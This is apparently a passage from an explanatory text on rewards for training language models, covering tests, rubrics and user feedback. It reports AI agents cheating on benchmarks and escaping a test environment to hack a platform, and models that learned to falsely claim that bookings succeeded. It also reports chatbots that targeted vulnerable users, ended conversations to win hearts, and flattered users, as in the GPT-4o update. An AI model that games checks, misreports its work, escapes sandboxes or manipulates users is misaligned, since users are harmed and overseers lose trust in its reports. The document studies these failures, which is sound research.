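An incomplete test can give full marks to a genuine but poor solution. A model can also cheat, for instance by finding the stored answers or changing the test. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, calls this reward hacking and defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Because human inspectors and AI judges can miss it, Efroni adds deliberate loopholes to programming tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

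Cheating also occurs on benchmarks without deliberate loopholes. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of past evaluations and confirmed that some agents had solved tasks using information they were not supposed to have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

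The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of cheating rates, in December 2026. It lists how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that InternetUA reported from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
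| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary enormously, even among models from one developer. The test can't identify the cause because the models differ in size, data, training rewards and safeguards, and it didn't vary these one at a time. The low rates among the top models show that a highly capable model need not cheat often on tasks like these.

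InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A flawed test can therefore cause harm beyond rewarding a few bad programs.

### Rubrics as rewards

Most writing has no test suite, and a single score from an AI judge gives little indication of what the judge valued. A rubric divides the judgment into separate criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents a method that gives each criterion a weight. A simple way to combine the criteria is a weighted average,

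$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With one criterion, such as whether the final answer is correct, this becomes an ordinary checkable reward.

Experts can write the criteria, or developers can produce them automatically. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes QuRL, which extracts criteria for each question from web pages and uses them as rewards for GRPO. The survey also cites a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalize faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions that still reach the right answer.

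The weights can create problems of their own. Suppose a rubric for a question about medication has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Brief answer with the right dose | Polished answer with the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns about interactions with other drugs | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
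| **Weighted average** | | **0.4** | **0.6** |

If GRPO sampled only these two answers, it would make the dangerous one more likely. Every criterion is sensible and the dose has the largest weight, but the other three criteria together outweigh it. Making the dose a blocking criterion, as FrontierCode does with its essential requirements, would reduce the dangerous answer's score to zero.

If a rubric lists only things to include, training encourages a policy to include everything, because extra text can earn points and never loses any. An AI grader also makes errors, and a policy can learn to write phrases that the grader wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion. Penalties for padding or false statements can help, but the developer has to anticipate the problem.

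*JudgmentBench* showed through lawyers' scores that rubrics don't necessarily produce more accurate judgments either. One weakness was that some criteria gave better and worse answers the same points, which also matters in training. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same result on a criterion, then that criterion, however important, doesn't affect which responses the update favors.

### Inspecting and correcting a reward

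The main argument for explicit rewards is that developers can inspect and correct them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that separate criteria make the training signal easier to interpret. In the medication example, a developer who saw the dangerous answer score 0.6 could trace the error to the weights and correct them before training again. A DPO developer who found the same flaw would have no rule to edit. They would have to add or relabel pairs and hope the policy generalized correctly from them.

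This advantage is strongest for tests, formulas and rubrics. A learned reward model outputs an explicit number, but the reasons for that number are spread across the model's weights. Developers can still probe it, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their edited summaries. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of people in summaries, and the largest reward model scored the accurate version higher 97.2% of the time. Such probes can reveal a bias toward length, but removing the bias usually takes new data or a change in training. Developers can probe DPO's implicit reward in the same way, so learned reward models have less of an advantage over DPO than written rules do.

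Inspection takes considerable work even when the rules are visible. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had people and AI agents check its prompts, criteria and reference solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differed from the code the project had originally accepted. One AI agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Without that check, insecure code could have served as the benchmark's correct answer.

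Some reward hacking can also remain after a reward is corrected. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models hacked less when the reward took the correct answer into account, and that larger models hacked less than smaller ones. But even with the better reward and clean data, the 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

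## User approval as the reward

Chatbot users know what they are trying to do, while paid annotators and rubric writers have to guess. Users also react to answers constantly and without pay, and a developer can turn those reactions into a reward. But users can react only to what they notice, and they often react to how an answer makes them feel.

### From reactions to training data

| Signal | What the developer trains on | Who gives it | What it leaves out |
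|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A label of 1 or 0 for one response | Users who bother to click | Everyone else's opinion |
| Emoji reaction | 1 for a reaction, 0 for none | Mostly users who feel warmly about the conversation | Whether silence means satisfaction, indifference or annoyance |
| Continued use | 1 if the user keeps chatting or comes back, 0 if not | Every user | Why the user stayed or left |
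| Vote between two answers | A preferred and a rejected response | Users who see two answers and choose | Whether either answer was good |

Thumbs and emoji reactions label one response at a time, so developers use them to fit a reward model or to train with KTO instead of standard DPO. Votes between two responses are pairwise preferences, so they work with DPO or a Bradley–Terry reward model. Continued use is the hardest signal to interpret, because a user may leave when an answer has solved the problem and keep chatting when it hasn't.

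A reward based on user reactions can be distorted even if every reaction is sincere, because it leaves out users who don't react. Suppose a correct answer to a tax question satisfies 90% of readers, but only 1 in 2,000 adds a heart. A warm goodbye satisfies 60%, and 1 in 500 adds a heart. A model trained to predict hearts would rate the goodbye as four times as likely to get one.

### Training on hearts

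*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes almost exactly this experiment on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could add a heart to any response, and about 0.1% of responses received one. The researchers labeled these responses 1 and all others 0, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million examples. They included extra hearted responses so that these made up 10% of the data.

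The reward model was good at predicting which versions of the chatbot would earn more hearts from real users. Across ten versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

Han and colleagues then tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' comparisons. The team kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each model answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

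| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The smaller increase is less certain because it was barely statistically significant and the calculation treated every prompt as independent, even though one user can leave many hearts.

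Responses became more cheerful without becoming longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model with the largest weight on hearts learned to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye several times in a row. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

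In the overoptimization experiments described earlier, a learned reward stopped predicting the judgments it was meant to predict. Here the reward model correctly predicted that users would add more hearts, but helpfulness still fell, so more accurate prediction would not have fixed the problem. The paper's abstract reports 28% more hearts, and its introduction adds "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the model with this gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score.

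Rewarding hearts also discouraged justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

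OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, from May 2, said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

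This explanation was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs reward. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs was, because according to the earlier account, OpenAI already used such clicks to shape its models.

Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, and if users click thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model will score better on both.

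Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. They were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

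By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a release even when A/B tests look good.

In comments reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and has since left OpenAI, goes further and calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could accept both points by using thumbs-down clicks to find faults and leaving thumbs-up clicks out of the reward.

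### When a few users reward harm

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, the chatbot played a therapist to users who wanted approval for harmful behavior such as drug use, and it learned to encourage that behavior.

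Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward this encouragement. The model learned to identify these vulnerable users from details in their background descriptions, and it encouraged them while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who read 100 random conversations would find about two with vulnerable users. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

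Two safeguards had limited success. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

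The researchers chose scenarios where they expected such behavior and had language models play the users. Their results show that this training can teach a small model from 2024 to manipulate users, but they don't indicate how often commercial chatbots do so.

### Do people rate flattery higher?

Experiments with real people suggest that they often do, up to a point. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

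Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and became more convinced that they were right. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 10–28%, with the smallest drop for real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

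The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery because it had no neutral condition. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot in the live experiment was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would dislike that even if they valued honest advice. Also, nobody independently judged who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologize.

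In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. A developer relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these users would not have learned which chatbot helped them more.

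Developers don't usually instruct their models to flatter, so how a model behaves without special instructions matters too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with instructions to prioritize accuracy, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, 81.9% of the model's final answers were correct when it was told to prioritize accuracy, 59.6% when it had no special instructions, and 8.7% when it was told to be strongly sycophantic.

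In a separate test, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Adding sycophancy to the ordinary version did not significantly increase satisfaction, respect or trust. The four versions also did not differ significantly in how much they helped another 198 people improve their emails. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

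Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found limits to the appeal of flattery. Their experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. Users rated a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and they were slightly less inclined to use it again.

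| Experiment | More critical chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Which one users rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told users they were wrong | Told users they were right | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Prioritized accuracy | Had no special instructions | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Had no special instructions | Flattered users on instruction | No clear difference |
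| Bo and colleagues | Corrected misconceptions | Went along with misconceptions | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Behaved like current models | Flattered users more | More critical |

The results are consistent if user approval rises as a chatbot becomes less critical, then levels off or falls somewhere near the behavior of current models. Training on approval would then keep models at a level of agreement where they abandon many correct answers under pressure, but it would not make them ever more flattering.

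Agreeable advice can still help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them slightly more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. The chatbot's arguments were one-sided but contained useful information. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected people to move further apart.

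*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports that people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, while one-sided facts made their opinions more extreme. A chatbot might therefore present both sides and still be warm and enjoyable. But a developer can't tell from a single thumbs-up whether the user liked the validation or the one-sided facts.

### Votes have the same weakness

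Asking users to compare answers doesn't remove the appeal of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot in random order, without labels. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

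Training data can contain the same preference. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had a language model describe how the answers differed, then checked which differences predicted the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. Using DPO on these pairs instead of fitting a reward model would not remove the pattern, because both methods learn from the same choices.

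For the most difficult misconceptions, the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored a well-written answer endorsing the user's mistake higher than a helpful correction almost half the time. But using the model to select answers increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, so preference data can both encourage and discourage it.

Public votes add a competitive incentive, because a high rank on Chatbot Arena is good publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Testing many variants and publishing only the best result inflates the ranking even if nobody trains on the votes. If 27 equally good variants had scores with a random error of 10 points (standard deviation), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

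Training on data from the site also helps. Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, which raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Chatbot Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. There was no comparable gain on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Some of the improvement may be real, since the prompts come from actual users, but it is specific to the site's voters and the questions they ask.

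A model tuned for votes can differ greatly from the one people receive. Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 optimized for conversation. The version it released to developers ranked much lower when the site later tested it.

### Three meanings of "what users want"

"User approval" can mean what users choose now, what they would endorse on reflection, or what benefits them. Someone who has quarreled with a friend might enjoy hearing that the friend was at fault, but a week later might wish the chatbot had asked about the friend's side. The most beneficial answer might be one that saved the friendship, even if the person never realized it.

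Hearts, thumbs and votes mostly record immediate choices. Surveys come closer to recording what people value on reflection. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet participants in Naveed and Fain's own study were less satisfied with the version that held on to correct answers more reliably. Both findings can be true, because a person can value truth in general and still dislike being corrected, or dislike the way it is done.

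Reflection doesn't guarantee benefit either. The novices who fixed machine-learning programs had time to think about both chatbots, but many didn't know that one had misled them. They also needed information about the results. Even a well-informed person may choose something harmful, such as help planning a dangerous climb, so a developer who aims only at benefit will sometimes have to overrule a considered choice.

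Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. People often construct a preference on the spot from their values and reasons, and a record of the choice omits those reasons. Some values may be impossible to weigh on one scale, in which case no single reward can represent them. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the AI. If a chatbot persuades a user to enjoy constant praise, more praise satisfies the new preference but not the old one.

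"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and letting the people it affects negotiate those standards. We already judge professionals this way. A good editor points out a weak argument even if the writer would rather hear praise. This approach would give a developer a reason to reject the GPT-4o update even though users liked it. But OpenAI already had a written standard against sycophancy and released the update anyway, so a standard also needs a test that can stop a release.

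The main objection is that a designer has to write the standard and can mistake personal taste for the user's good. Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy partly against Reddit users' verdicts, which they acknowledge may reflect the norms of a particular population. Users also disagree about when validation is harmful. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one Reddit user warns that ChatGPT's validation isolates people from friends who are trying to help, while another describes a woman whose mental health and life had improved because of it.

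Appeals to a user's welfare can also excuse manipulation. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. That reasoning may not reveal how the models arrived at those answers, but it is a reason not to accept "it's for the user's benefit" as a safeguard.

Giving users more control avoids some of this paternalism. In its earlier account, OpenAI said that no single default can suit everyone and promised a choice of personalities, along with ways for the public to influence the default. But the choices that Ibrahim and colleagues observed suggest that many users would pick a flattering personality. A developer could give more weight to instructions a user writes in advance, such as "be blunt about my drafts", than to the same user's reaction to a blunt answer. Such instructions are still the user's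 own judgment, made before the criticism could hurt.

### Measuring satisfaction later

OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The simplest measure of this is whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

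These are correlations, and users who like chatbots may both add hearts and return. The link is also weak at realistic rates. Even if hearts caused people to return, the increase of 0.028 percentage points in Meta's experiment would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Returning also doesn't prove that users benefit, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic source.

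Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people with the neutral one did. These measures would therefore not have revealed any problem, even after three weeks.

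The groups differed when the researchers asked about life outside the chat. Satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect is small and came from an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group also spent no less time with others. But the result shows that the choice of question can matter more than the delay.

Another approach is to show people the consequences of advice before they judge it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen after a user followed the chatbot's advice, such as whether a recommended product had the features the user needed, and then collected feedback. Models trained on this hindsight feedback helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate feedback, and people were also more satisfied with them. The method is limited by the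 quality of the simulation, and a purchase is much easier to simulate than a friendship.

Long-term outcomes are hard to use as a reward for individual answers, because a change over three weeks may depend on dozens of conversations and on everything else in a person's life. Han and colleagues also warn that signals such as retention are much harder to model than heart reactions. A developer can still use long-term outcomes to choose between finished models, by randomly assigning each user to one model and asking them weeks later how their projects or relationships are going.
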